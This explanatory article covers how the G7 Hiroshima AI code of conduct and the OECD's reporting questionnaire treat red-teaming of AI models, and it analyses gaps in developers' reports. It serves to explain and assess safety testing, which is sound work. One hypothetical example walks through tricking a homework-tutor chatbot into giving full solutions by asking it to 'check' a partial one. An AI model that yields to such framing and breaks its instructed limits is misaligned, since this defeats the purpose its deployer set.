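# Red-teaming in the G7 Hiroshima code of conduct and in developers' reports to the OECD

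## The G7 code, the OECD's role and what red-teaming is

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) is an initiative on advanced artificial intelligence that the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large industrial democracies, began in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. Its main product is a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, which the G7 published in October 2023. Under the first of the code's 11 actions, developers should test their systems for dangers, for example by red-teaming. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that the developer can fix the fault before someone else exploits it. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris, opened a public questionnaire on which developers report how they follow the code. Twenty-five organisations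 answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Why the code binds nobody

Singh (2023), in *G7 Hiroshima Summit*, describes the G7 as an informal grouping of seven advanced economies: the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada. Crouse (2023), in *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*, adds that the European Union also takes part. One country holds the presidency and hosts the summit each year, so the code's history spans the presidencies of Japan in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026.

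The G7 has no parliament or court, so a government that wants companies to obey a G7 agreement has to pass a law at home. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" while governments work out more lasting rules. It allows jurisdictions to put its actions into practice in different ways and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

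The OECD has no more power over developers here than the G7 does. It is a forum where governments work out policy together, and it says it works with over 100 countries (OECD, 2025). Unlike the G7, it has a permanent staff, which is probably why the G7 gave it the job of writing the questions, collecting the answers and putting them online. In the disclaimer above the published reports, the OECD states that participation is voluntary and that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit. Taking part does not certify that a company complies with the code, and the company alone is responsible for the accuracy of its answers.

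Some observers think this voluntary arrangement is too weak. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, welcomed the first reports but urged the G7 leaders in June 2025 to turn the principles into enforceable law. CAIDP argues in *Hiroshima AI Process* that voluntary commitments cannot give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first round of reports, surveyed the AI community and interviewed people who had designed or used the questionnaire. They concluded that its flexibility allowed very different organisations to take part but made their answers hard to compare. Both views seem partly right. A binding rule would reach developers that don't take part, but the voluntary questionnaire has drawn written answers from several of the largest AI companies.

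### From Hiroshima to the first reports

At the Hiroshima summit of 19 to 21 May 2023, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. They wanted the discussions to take place by the end of the year, in cooperation with the OECD, and suggested topics including governance, intellectual property and transparency.

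That work produced the code on 30 October 2023, together with a shorter companion text, the guiding principles. The two share 11 headings, and the code adds detail under each. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders welcomed both documents, called on developers to commit to the code, and promised to review the texts as the technology changed.

On 1 December the G7 (2023) digital and technology ministers combined the code and the principles with an OECD report on generative AI and a set of joint projects to form the Comprehensive Policy Framework. They also adopted a work plan, which said they would consult the OECD and others and propose "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help keep developers accountable. This commitment led to the questionnaire. On 6 December the G7 (2023) leaders endorsed the framework and the work plan.

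Italy then took over the presidency, and the ministers met in Verona and Trento in March 2024. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), usually known as the Trento Declaration, they committed themselves to putting the code into practice. An annex, the G7's *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, repeated the call for monitoring but narrowed it to organisations that commit to the code "on a voluntary basis". The monitoring tools would foster accountability and help find out whether the code has any effect.

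The OECD drafted a questionnaire with help from businesses, academics and civil society groups, and tested it from 9 July to 6 September 2024. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries took part, including AI developers, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit AI systems. The plan was then to compare the draft with other reporting schemes, cut what those schemes already covered, and build an online form.

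The finished questionnaire opened on 7 February 2025, with a first deadline of 15 April. Thirteen companies had already pledged to complete it. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications records that the first 19 reports appeared in April. Later reports brought the first-round total to 25, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In May 2026 the OECD replaced the questionnaire with a shorter version 2.0, designed with small and medium-sized companies in mind (OECD, 2026).

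The meaning of "monitoring" shifted over time. In 2023 and 2024, the ministers wrote of tools to hold developers to account. At the launch, the OECD still described the questionnaire as a way to monitor how the code was applied, but developers fill it in about themselves and nobody checks their answers. The reports can still be useful, but each is a company's own account of its testing, and readers should weigh it as one.

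### What red-teaming is

The term "red-teaming" comes from military exercises and computer security, where a "red team" plays the attacker against its own side. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of AI red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in a system, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration.

Suppose a company is about to release a mathematics chatbot for schools that should give pupils hints but never the full solution to their homework. A tester's goal is to get a full solution out of it. She first asks for one outright, and the chatbot declines and offers a hint. She then writes that she is a teacher preparing an answer sheet, and it declines again. On the third attempt, she pastes in a solution with most of the lines missing and asks the chatbot to check it for mistakes. It fills in all the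 missing lines, giving her the full solution.

She records this failure, including the exact wording, the model version and how often the trick works when she repeats it, say seven times in ten. The developers then change the tutor's instructions or train it further on similar examples. Finally, she retests with the same message and several rewordings, since a fix may block one phrase without removing the weakness. She also checks that the tutor still helps a pupil who honestly wants a finished solution checked, because a tutor that refuses everything would pass the first test but be useless.

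If the tester had stopped after two attempts, the tutor would have looked sound. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but not that none remains. How reassuring a clean result is depends on how hard the testers tried, including how many there were, what skills and time they had, and which version of the system they could reach. A company that writes only that it "red-teams its models" leaves out all of these details.

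An evaluation is different from red-teaming, though developers often run the two together. It is a repeatable measurement of what a model can do or how it behaves, usually for a risk the developer already knows about. If the company in the example collected 200 messages like the third one, ran them against every new version of the tutor and recorded the share that produced a full solution, that would be an evaluation. Evaluations are better than red-teaming for tracking whether a known weakness is shrinking, but worse for finding unexpected ones.

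Practitioners disagree about what counts as red-teaming. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study with practitioners, two participants at firms that test other companies' systems described it as simulated attack to find technical risks. A risk manager in the same study likened it to content moderation done in advance, to keep a system from producing harmful material. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports that the field has no consensus on the practice's scope, its structure or how to assess it, and relays a concern that some of it is more for show than for protection. Two companies can therefore truthfully report red-teaming and mean rather different things by it.

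### By hand or by machine

In manual red-teaming a person writes the messages and reads the replies, as the tester did with the tutor. In automated red-teaming a program does much of this. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), an AI model or a set of templates usually generates the hostile messages, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) sometimes grades the replies. Testers can also combine the two methods by writing a first batch of messages that work and having a model produce many similar ones. With the tutor, a model could turn the third message into a thousand variants across algebra and geometry, while a second model flags each reply that contains a full solution.

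The argument for automating red-teaming is mostly about cost and speed. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) points out that manual work requires skilled people, long planning and a lot of time, and that it cannot keep pace with fast-changing threats. The review is about computer security in general, but its argument also applies to AI models, since a developer may have to test a new version every few weeks.

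The argument against fully automating red-teaming is that it requires human judgement. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to measure whether a red-teaming exercise has succeeded, and concludes that automation should complement human testers. Without such a measure, a large number of automated attacks is weak evidence of success. The attacks may all be variants of one trick, and an automatic grader misses whatever its makers did not think to look for. The paper also compares the push for automation with what happened in content moderation, and argues that keeping people involved can protect testers' expertise and well-being as well as improve the results.

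*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) groups earlier manual red-teaming exercises by size, from fewer than 100 testers to 1,000 or more, and by type of tester: specialists in red-teaming, experts in a subject such as medicine, and crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. The right choice of testers depends on the risk, since almost anyone can recognise an insult but only someone trained in chemistry can tell whether a model's instructions for making a toxic compound would work.

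### Who does the testing

An internal red team consists of the developer's own employees. They can start early, on versions that outsiders are not allowed to see, and can work where intellectual property or legal limits make outside testing impractical. OpenAI's paper recommends using them at the start of a larger campaign to find the areas on which outside testers should concentrate. Their weakness is that they work for the company whose product they are judging and may share its blind spots.

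*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* uses "external" broadly, for any testing by outside stakeholders, sometimes in collaboration with the developer. This includes three quite different relationships.

- An outside contractor is a person or firm that the developer hires to test. The developer pays, and will normally decide what the contractor tests and whether anyone else reads the results.
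- An independent evaluator is an outside organisation that chooses its own questions and reaches its own conclusions. It still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, so its independence is a matter of degree.
- A government institute is a public body that a state sets up to test advanced models, as Britain did with its AI Security Institute. It has no product to sell, but it may have reasons of security to keep its findings from the public.

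The code asks for external testing that is "independent" but does not define the word. A report that mentions only "external red-teaming" could mean anything from a contractor whose client controls the results to an evaluator that is free to publish bad news. The contractor gives the public much less assurance.

### Why the reports are worth reading

People outside a company seldom see its red-teaming. The tests often take place before release and under confidentiality agreements, and some findings would serve as instructions for misuse if the developer published them in full. Bogen and colleagues distinguish a company's internal records of its risk management from its public disclosures, which typically contain less detail. Customers, researchers and governments have to rely on the disclosures.

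The most detailed of these is usually the system card, also called a model card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, limits and safeguards. A system card covers one model or a small family of models. A report to the OECD covers an organisation's practices more broadly and in less detail, such as who tests, at what stage, and what happens to the results. Since every organisation answers the same questions, readers can compare a frontier laboratory with a telephone company under common headings, which system cards do not provide.

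The OECD advertised comparable information as a main benefit when it launched the questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues found that the open format had so far limited comparison. They doubt that public reporting alone is enough to ensure that companies manage risks thoroughly, but they think it can show which risks an organisation takes seriously and help companies and policymakers learn from what others do.

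If a company's report does not mention a practice, this shows only that the company did not disclose it there. For example, a company that does not mention outside testers may have none, or it may describe them in a system card, or the employee who filled in the form may have been in a hurry.

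## What the code asks developers to test and publish

Most of the 11 actions in the eight-page code have little to do with testing and cover subjects such as cybersecurity, watermarks and personal data. Four actions are relevant to red-teaming. Action 1 covers testing and fixing the problems found, Action 2 flaws found after release, Action 3 public reports, and Action 4 the information developers share with each other and with governments.

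All four apply to "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses). The G7 sets no threshold of size or ability, so each developer has to decide whether its systems are advanced enough.

### The sentence that mentions red-teaming

Action 1 mainly asks developers to use "diverse internal and independent external testing measures, through a combination of methods for evaluations", and gives red-teaming as its example. It then asks them to apply "appropriate mitigation" to the risks and vulnerabilities they identify.

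"Diverse" describes the tests, not the people who run them, so five engineers with the same training could satisfy the wording by running five different kinds of test. The G7 mentions a "diverse set of stakeholders" in Action 2, but only as people who should be able to report flaws.

The firmest part of the sentence may be its call for both "internal" and "independent external" testing. A developer that tests only with its own staff, however good they are, has done half of what the G7 asks.

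"Independent" is a much looser term. The code does not define it, and the G7 sets no requirements for payment, access or freedom to publish. A developer could therefore call testing independent whether a consultancy spent two days on it and wrote a confidential memo, or a university laboratory spent six weeks on it and published its findings.

The phrase "such as" makes red-teaming an example, not a requirement. A "combination" implies at least two methods, but a developer could combine a standard benchmark with an outside audit and never ask anyone to attack the model. Action 3 lists red-teaming results among the things a public report should include, which suggests that the G7 expected developers of the most advanced systems to have some. But that list also begins with "for example", so a developer could follow the code to the letter without red-teaming.

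The sentence also treats red-teaming as one method of evaluation, although in practice the two terms often mean different things. A company that uses the code's vocabulary to report "extensive evaluations" may have done red-teaming or some other kind of testing.

The stated aim of this work is that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks". The G7 doesn't say how likely or severe a risk must be to count as unreasonable, or who decides. If a red team gets a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, the developer can't learn from the code whether to release the model.

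### Where and when to test, and what to record

The second half of Action 1 says that testing "should take place in secure environments". The G7 doesn't define the phrase there, but Action 6 uses a similar one when it asks developers to store and work with model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, in a suitably secure environment with limited access. This is meant to reduce the risk of unauthorised access or release. An unreleased model could be stolen during testing. The test itself could also do damage, so a tester checking whether a model can break into computers should have it attack dummy machines on a closed network.

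Developers should also test at "several checkpoints throughout the AI lifecycle", especially before deployment. The G7 doesn't list the checkpoints, but a single round of red-teaming, however thorough, wouldn't count as several. For a language model, the natural checkpoints would be after the main training, after the later training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, just before release, and whenever the company adds something important, such as the ability to browse the web. Early tests can show what the model can do without safeguards, while late ones show what users will encounter.

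Under Action 1, developers should "seek to enable traceability" of datasets, processes and decisions. If a red team gets a model to recite somebody's medical history, for example, the records of a traceable project show which dataset contained it and who approved that dataset. Developers should also document their testing and mitigation, and keep the technical documentation up to date. Action 1 does not oblige them to show these records to anyone outside the company.

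### The seven risk areas

When they design their tests, organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". "Commit" is a strong verb for a voluntary text, but the thing they commit to is attention. The list has seven entries:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as AI that makes it easier for people outside governments to develop weapons.
2. Offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The G7 adds that the same skills can be useful for defence.
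3. Risks to health and safety, including the effects of AI systems that interact with each other or use tools. The examples are control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure.
4. Self-replication, meaning models that make copies of themselves, and models that train other models.
5. Risks to society, individuals and communities, such as harmful bias, discrimination, and breaches of privacy or data protection law.
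6. Threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation and, again, harm to privacy.
7. Chain reactions, in which one event has effects that spread to an entire city, field of activity or community.

Red-teaming suits some of these risks better than others. A chemist can ask a model how to make a toxic compound and judge the reply the same day. Bias is harder to catch this way because one reply about one job applicant is weak evidence. The tester has to compare many replies about different groups, which is closer to an evaluation. Chain reactions are harder still because the damage depends on the responses of many other people and systems, which a tester can't easily reproduce in a laboratory. Even a diligent developer will probably have more red-teaming to report on weapons and hacking than on chain reactions.

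The words "as appropriate" allow a developer to leave out a risk that doesn't apply to its product. That seems sensible for a company whose model only transcribes speech. But the G7 doesn't ask the developer to say which risks it left out, or why, so a reader can't tell whether the developer considered a missing risk or overlooked it.

### What developers should publish

Under Action 3, developers should publish transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases". The G7 lists four things that the reports and their supporting documents should include, "for example":

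- details of the evaluations for safety, security, societal and human rights risks;
- what the system can do, and the limitations that affect how people should use it;
- an assessment of its effects on safety and society, such as bias and threats to privacy;
- the results of red-teaming conducted to judge whether the system is fit to move "beyond the development stage".

The last item is the code's clearest request for openness about red-teaming, and it concerns results, so a company that describes its red team's size and methods but none of its findings hasn't fulfilled it. The G7 doesn't specify how much a developer has to disclose. A statement such as "We found no critical issues" could count as a result, and so could a table with the success rate of every type of attack before and after the fix. The item covers only the tests that inform the decision to release a system, not red-teaming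 of a product already on the market.

Action 3 does not explicitly exempt findings that would help an attacker, although the words "for example" leave a developer free to withhold them. Action 4 asks developers to share information "responsibly" with industry, governments, civil society and academia. This information includes evaluation reports and details of dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. A company that discovers a phrase that reliably makes a model give instructions for a weapon could therefore tell a government and other developers privately, and describe the flaw to the public only in general terms. The G7 adds that such reporting should protect intellectual property, which gives companies another reason to withhold details.

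The G7 also asks developers to establish or join bodies that work on shared standards (Action 4) and encourages them to work with standards organisations on testing methods (Action 10). These requests matter for Action 3 because two companies' results are hard to compare if each has chosen its own attacks and definition of success.

### Flaws that outsiders find after release

Under Action 2, developers should monitor their systems after release for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and act on what they find. The G7 also encourages them to "consider, for example, facilitating third-party and user discovery" of flaws through bounties, contests or prizes.

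In a bounty scheme, a company pays outsiders only if they find and report a weakness, whereas it pays a hired red team whether or not the team finds anything. Bounty participants also usually choose their own targets. A bounty can therefore bring in many more people and ideas, but it is a poor substitute for testing before release because the public is already using the system when the bounty runs.

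The G7 only encourages developers to consider bounties, which it gives as an example. A developer could therefore consider one, decide against it and still have followed this part of Action 2.

### Firmer and looser versions of the same text

Much of this language predates the code. In July 2023 the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) set out eight voluntary commitments by American AI companies. Several passages in the code match it closely, and the entry on cyber capabilities is nearly identical. The White House also promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct, so the G7's drafters probably started from the American text.

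The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* has almost the same sentence about testing as the code. The principles have "a combination of methods such as red-teaming", and the code inserts "for evaluations" after "methods". The insertion probably changes nothing in practice, and the text the code adds around that sentence matters much more.

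| | White House, July 2023 | Guiding principles, October 2023 | Code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | A commitment, both internal and external | An example of a testing method | An example of an evaluation method |
| Risk areas for testing | Five | None | Seven |
| Secure environments and checkpoints | Neither | Neither | Both |
| Bounties, contests or prizes | A commitment, which an existing bug bounty can satisfy | No mention | An option to consider |
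| Published test results | Results of adversarial testing | "Meaningful information", with no list | Results of red-teaming, as one example |

The G7 kept the American list of risks and added others, including nuclear weapons, disinformation and single events that set off a chain of harm. But it turned the firm commitments on red-teaming and bounties into suggestions, perhaps because the two texts had different audiences. The American commitments came from a few large companies, and those that mention particular models covered only generative models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then available. The G7 was writing for organisations of every kind, including universities and public bodies, in many countries.

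The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, from December 2023, also covers organisations that supply or use AI systems. It repeats the 11 headings without the detail and adds a twelfth principle, on trustworthy and responsible use, but doesn't mention red-teaming. Neither set of principles contains a statement about red-teaming results, so anyone who wants to hold a developer to one has to rely on the code.

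### Who decides how much testing is enough

The preamble asks organisations to follow the actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks". This is reasonable as a general idea, since a start-up with a chatbot for restaurant bookings shouldn't need weapons experts to test it.

The developer assesses the risk itself, but it often needs tests to do so. A company that has never tested whether its model can help with biological weapons may assume that the risk is low, conclude that light testing is "commensurate", and never learn that it was wrong. Independent external testing could reveal the mistake, but the developer also chooses the testers and what they test.

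The European Union has since come closer than the G7 code to setting a minimum that doesn't depend on the developer's own view of the risk. In July 2025 the European Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the EU code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. According to an online wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must have independent external evaluators test their models. They can claim an exemption only if they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if they can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The G7 code doesn't require developers to give a reason for not using outside testers.

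### The case for a broad text, and the case against

The EU could write in more detail because it was writing for one legal system and its text was backed by a law. The G7 needed wording that seven countries and the EU could all accept. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) reports that the EU had passed a comprehensive AI law and Canada was working on one, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred lighter rules for particular sectors. Habuka and Socol de la Osa still found a large overlap between the code and each government's own AI policies. They see the code as a common reference point that could spare companies from meeting different demands in every country.

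They also point out that a voluntary text can have practical effects. Companies can write it into contracts, legislators can borrow from it, and courts can take it into account when deciding who is liable for harm. They suggest that the text's loose description of "advanced" AI probably reflects a wish to keep up with the technology.

Another argument for keeping the code broad is that the science of testing models was unsettled. In 2023, the White House called model evaluation, including red-teaming, "an open area of scientific inquiry", so a code that prescribed one procedure then might have tied developers to a poor one.

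Even so, Habuka and Socol de la Osa conclude that the code's lack of specificity limits its practical use. They propose a glossary of agreed terms and note that nobody has settled whether computing power, training data or something else should determine which systems count as advanced. They also propose risk categories based on how much harm a system could do, common procedures for repeated audits, and standard formats for sharing information about incidents and for transparency reports. They suggest the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard as a possible model for the transparency reports.

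A standard report format would help red-teaming most, because it could require every developer to state how many testers took part, how long they worked, what access they had, and what they found. A glossary could define "independent".

The variety of organisations is a good reason for the code to let the amount of testing vary, but a weak reason to leave "independent" undefined. A definition wouldn't force a small company to hire anyone, because the company could report that it had no independent testing. Vague terms also weaken the practical effects that Habuka and Socol de la Osa hope for. For example, a customer whose contract requires "independent external testing" in the code's sense would struggle to prove a breach.

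### No revision since 2023

The G7 called the code a "living document", but no new version appears in the later record. CAIDP's timeline of the Hiroshima process, which runs to March 2026, lists only the code of October 2023. In March 2026 the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026), a voluntary group of 66 countries and regions that support the process, adopted an action plan of workshops, training and studies. The plan includes a project to map the code against a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), but no project to rewrite the code.

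The OECD (2026) still links version 2.0 of its questionnaire to the same code. The G7 digital ministers (2026) commended the new questionnaire the day after its launch and mentioned no change to the code. Terakawa (2026), in *Understanding the Hiroshima AI Process*, describes the Friends Group's plan as a shift from setting principles to applying them.

The G7 has in effect left the code's text unchanged and let others adapt the tools around it. The OECD, for instance, presents its second questionnaire as keeping pace with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. One advantage of a stable code is that reports from different years are based on the same wording. The risk list also remains fairly current, since it already included tool use and self-replication in 2023. But the terms left undefined then still have no definitions.

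Some governments have begun to fill the gaps domestically. Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, builds the Hiroshima principles into voluntary guidance. A marked-up translation from the communications ministry reproduces the code's testing clauses unchanged. An added footnote describes a red team as a team that checks defences from an attacker's point of view, and refers readers to a guide to red-teaming methods from Japan's AI Safety Institute. But Japan seems to have weakened the code's standing. Under the earlier wording, developers of advanced systems "should comply with" the code, while under the new wording they are apparently only encouraged to "refer to" it.

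### Eight elements for reading a company's report

The code has no official scoring system, so comparing reports requires a checklist. The one below, which neither the G7 nor the OECD uses, divides the testing clauses of Actions 1 and 3 into eight elements.

1. Internal testing by the developer's own staff.
2. Independent external testing by people outside the developer.
3. Several methods, with red-teaming among them.
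4. Several checkpoints, above all before deployment.
5. Secure test environments.
6. Coverage of the seven listed risk areas.
7. Findings that the developer documents and turns into mitigation.
8. Published red-teaming results.

The third element is stricter than the code, which gives red-teaming only as an example. A developer that uses other methods could miss this element and still be following Action 1. The list has no separate entries for bounties or private sharing with governments, because Actions 2 and 4 deal more with what happens around the tests than with the tests themselves. A bounty can still count as outside testing when a company describes one.

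Each element gets one of four marks, according to what the company wrote in its report:

- Concrete: the report gives specific facts, such as a number, a name, a date or a step in a procedure.
- General: the report affirms the practice, but in words that would fit almost any company, and gives no link to more detail.
- Linked only: the report gives no specifics itself and refers the reader to another page for them.
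- Absent: the report doesn't mention the practice.

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented company with a language model, submits this answer:

> Before every major release, our safety team of twelve spends three weeks attacking the model, by hand and with automated prompts. We also run 4,000 fixed test questions on each monthly version. We work with leading external experts. Our tests cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful bias. Testers log every failure with a severity score, and we fix the most severe ones before any release. The results are in our model card.

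| Element | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal testing | Concrete | Twelve people, three weeks |
| 2. Independent external testing | General | "Leading external experts" could be anyone |
| 3. Several methods | Concrete | Manual attacks, automated attacks and a fixed set of questions |
| 4. Several checkpoints | Concrete | Every month and before each major release |
| 5. Secure environments | Absent | No mention |
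| 6. Listed risks | Concrete, in part | Three of the seven areas |
| 7. Documentation and mitigation | Concrete | A log, a severity score and a rule for release |
| 8. Published results | Linked only | The model card may contain them |

Larkfield gets five concrete marks, one of them partial, but the total would be misleading because its answer is detailed about work inside the company and gives little detail on the two elements that would let an outsider check that work. One more sentence could change the second mark: "We paid two university chemists to test the final model for ten days, and they are free to publish their findings." Readers would then know who the testers were, who paid them, what they could access and whether they could speak openly. They would still have to judge whether the chemists were independent, but they would have the facts needed to do so.

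## How the OECD questionnaire asks about red-teaming, and who answered

The OECD does not ask for most of the facts that earned Larkfield its concrete marks, such as the twelve testers and the three weeks. A developer could answer every question about testing without saying who attacked the model, for how long, or with what result, so some of the gaps in companies' reports are due to the questionnaire.

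### Thirty-nine questions and no length limit

The first version of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections, which cover finding risks, managing them, public reporting, governance, the labelling of AI-generated content, research, and benefits to society. Testing comes up in the first three sections. Nearly every question has an open text box for a written answer.

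The OECD set no page limit or format, and Bogen and colleagues found that the first 24 reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Organisations could also choose whether to write about one model or the whole company. Thirteen described company-wide practice, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. This choice affects what readers learn about red-teaming, because testers attack a particular version of a model, while a company-wide answer tends to describe what usually happens.

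In its instructions, the OECD estimated that the form would take three to four hours, or roughly five minutes per question. In five minutes, a developer could paste in a paragraph from an existing policy but could hardly get figures from a red team and have a lawyer approve them.

Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, most of whom had drafted the answers. Some had mainly rearranged already public material, while others had to collect new information from colleagues. Many found the purpose of some questions unclear and did not know how much detail to give. The organisations also wrote for different readers, including governments, business customers, the general public and their own staff. A customer's engineers might want to know how a company tests its models,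 but a report for the general public would probably omit most of that.

According to Ema and colleagues, 17 organisations helped shape the questionnaire, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Their involvement probably made the questions easier for companies to answer, and it also gave future respondents a say in how much the OECD would ask of them.

### Where red-teaming comes up

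The table matches the eight testing elements to the questions in version 1. Some elements have their own question, while others come up only indirectly.

| Testing element | Question | What the OECD asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal testing | 1c | How the organisation tests whether a system is fit to leave development |
| 2. Independent external testing | 1f | Whether and how it uses independent outside expertise on risks |
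| 3. Several methods | 1b, 1c | What practices it uses to find risks, and how it tests, with red-teaming as an example |
| 4. Several checkpoints | 1b, 1c | What it does throughout the AI lifecycle, and before the end of development |
| 5. Secure environments | 2c | When and how it tests in them, "if at all" |
| 6. Listed risk areas | 1a | How it defines and classifies risks, with no list to respond to |
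| 7. Documentation and mitigation | 2b | How testing informs action on risks, with no mention of test records |
| 8. Published results | 3a(iii) | Whether its public documents include them |

In question 1c, the most important one for red-teaming, the OECD asks how an organisation conducts "testing (e.g., red-teaming)" to judge a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". The wording about fitness comes from Action 3 of the code. It concerns systems still in development, so a company that also red-teams products already on the market has to mention this elsewhere, for example under 2h, which covers risks after deployment. The OECD does not ask in 1c whether the testers are employees or outsiders.

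Question 1f covers outside involvement, but its wording is looser than the code's. The G7 asked for "independent external testing measures", whereas the OECD asks whether an organisation uses "external independent expertise" to identify, assess and evaluate risks. A law professor who comments on a company's list of risks provides expertise even if she never uses the model. A company could therefore answer yes to 1f without any outside testing, so a yes does not show that external red-teaming took place.

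Question 2b, on how testing informs action, gives a company the best chance to be specific. A good answer might trace one failure from discovery to fix to retest. But the company can also write that "findings feed into our mitigation process", which would be true of almost any developer.

The wording of question 3a(iii) is probably the main reason the reports contain so many links. The OECD asks which of several kinds of information, including the results of "red-teaming or other testing", the organisation's public documentation contains. It does not ask what the results were. The natural reply is "Yes, see our system cards", which leaves readers to find the right card and look for the results themselves. About a third of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues reviewed linked extensively to outside pages.

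### What a complete answer can leave out

None of the 39 questions asks how many people tested a system, how many hours they spent, what access they had or what they found. The OECD also does not ask whether outside evaluators may publish their conclusions.

Suppose two companies both write, "External experts red-team our models before release, and we fix the problems they find." The first hired two consultants for a day and gave them the same chatbot that customers use. The second gave 40 specialists a month with an unreleased model, with its safety filters switched off for some of the tests. That sentence answers 1c and the part of 1f about outside expertise for both companies, but readers could not tell from it how their testing differed.

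Several questions also combine separate matters in one text box. In 1e, the OECD asks which risk metrics an organisation uses and with what caveats, whether a wide range of people can report vulnerabilities, and whether the organisation rewards those who do. In 1f, it asks about outside expertise and then about channels through which third parties can report risks. A company might describe its reporting channel and not mention outside experts. A reader then can't tell whether it has none or the person filling in the form forgot the first half of the question.

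The OECD could have asked how many testers took part, how long the exercise lasted and whether evaluators were free to publish, and let organisations reply "not applicable" or "confidential". These facts would rarely help anyone attack a model. There are still reasons for asking in general terms. A company that buys in a model for customer service may have no red team, some findings would help attackers, and the OECD told organisations to leave out confidential data.

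### What the pilot participants wanted

The OECD heard complaints about its draft questions before the launch. The G7 Italian Presidency's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) summarises comments from the 20 organisations that tested the draft in summer 2024. They came from ten countries, five of them outside the G7 (Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland). The summary says the pilot began on 19 July, but the Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024) gives the date as 9 July.

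Participants praised the draft's broad coverage and its close fit with the code. Their requests for changes mostly concerned the work of filling it in:

| Request | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Merge repetitive questions | 14 of 20 |
| Allow bullet points, links and other formatting | 13 |
| Give clearer instructions, with word limits and examples | 12 |
| Explain ambiguous terms | 9 |
| Align the form with other voluntary schemes | 6 |
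| Explain how the OECD would use and share the answers | 6 |

Four of the six participants that asked how their answers would be used were worried about disclosing confidential or commercially sensitive information. Some participants also wanted to choose between full disclosure and publication only as part of aggregate results. The OECD later published every report in full.

The request to merge questions may explain why 1e and 1f each contain several. Merging shortened the form but made it easier to skip part of a question. The OECD did not adopt the word limits. Some people Ema and colleagues interviewed in 2025 again suggested a limit, after seeing that one company had filed about 10 pages and another about 60.

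Participants said that "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents" in particular needed explanation. The form still has no definitions, although "unreasonable risks" appears in its first question. The OECD does define advanced AI systems for the purpose of deciding who may take part. According to Bogen and colleagues, the term means machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition would cover spam filters as well as frontier models.

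The G7 members kept the pilot submissions confidential so that participants could speak freely, and the Presidency grouped the comments by theme. It is therefore unclear whether anybody objected to the questions on red-teaming or asked for more of them.

### What the OECD checks

The OECD does not verify what organisations write. According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links work. An answer to a red-teaming question that consisted of a working link to the company's home page would probably pass these checks.

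Each organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD may ask for supporting information that it does not publish, but it does not promise to ask.

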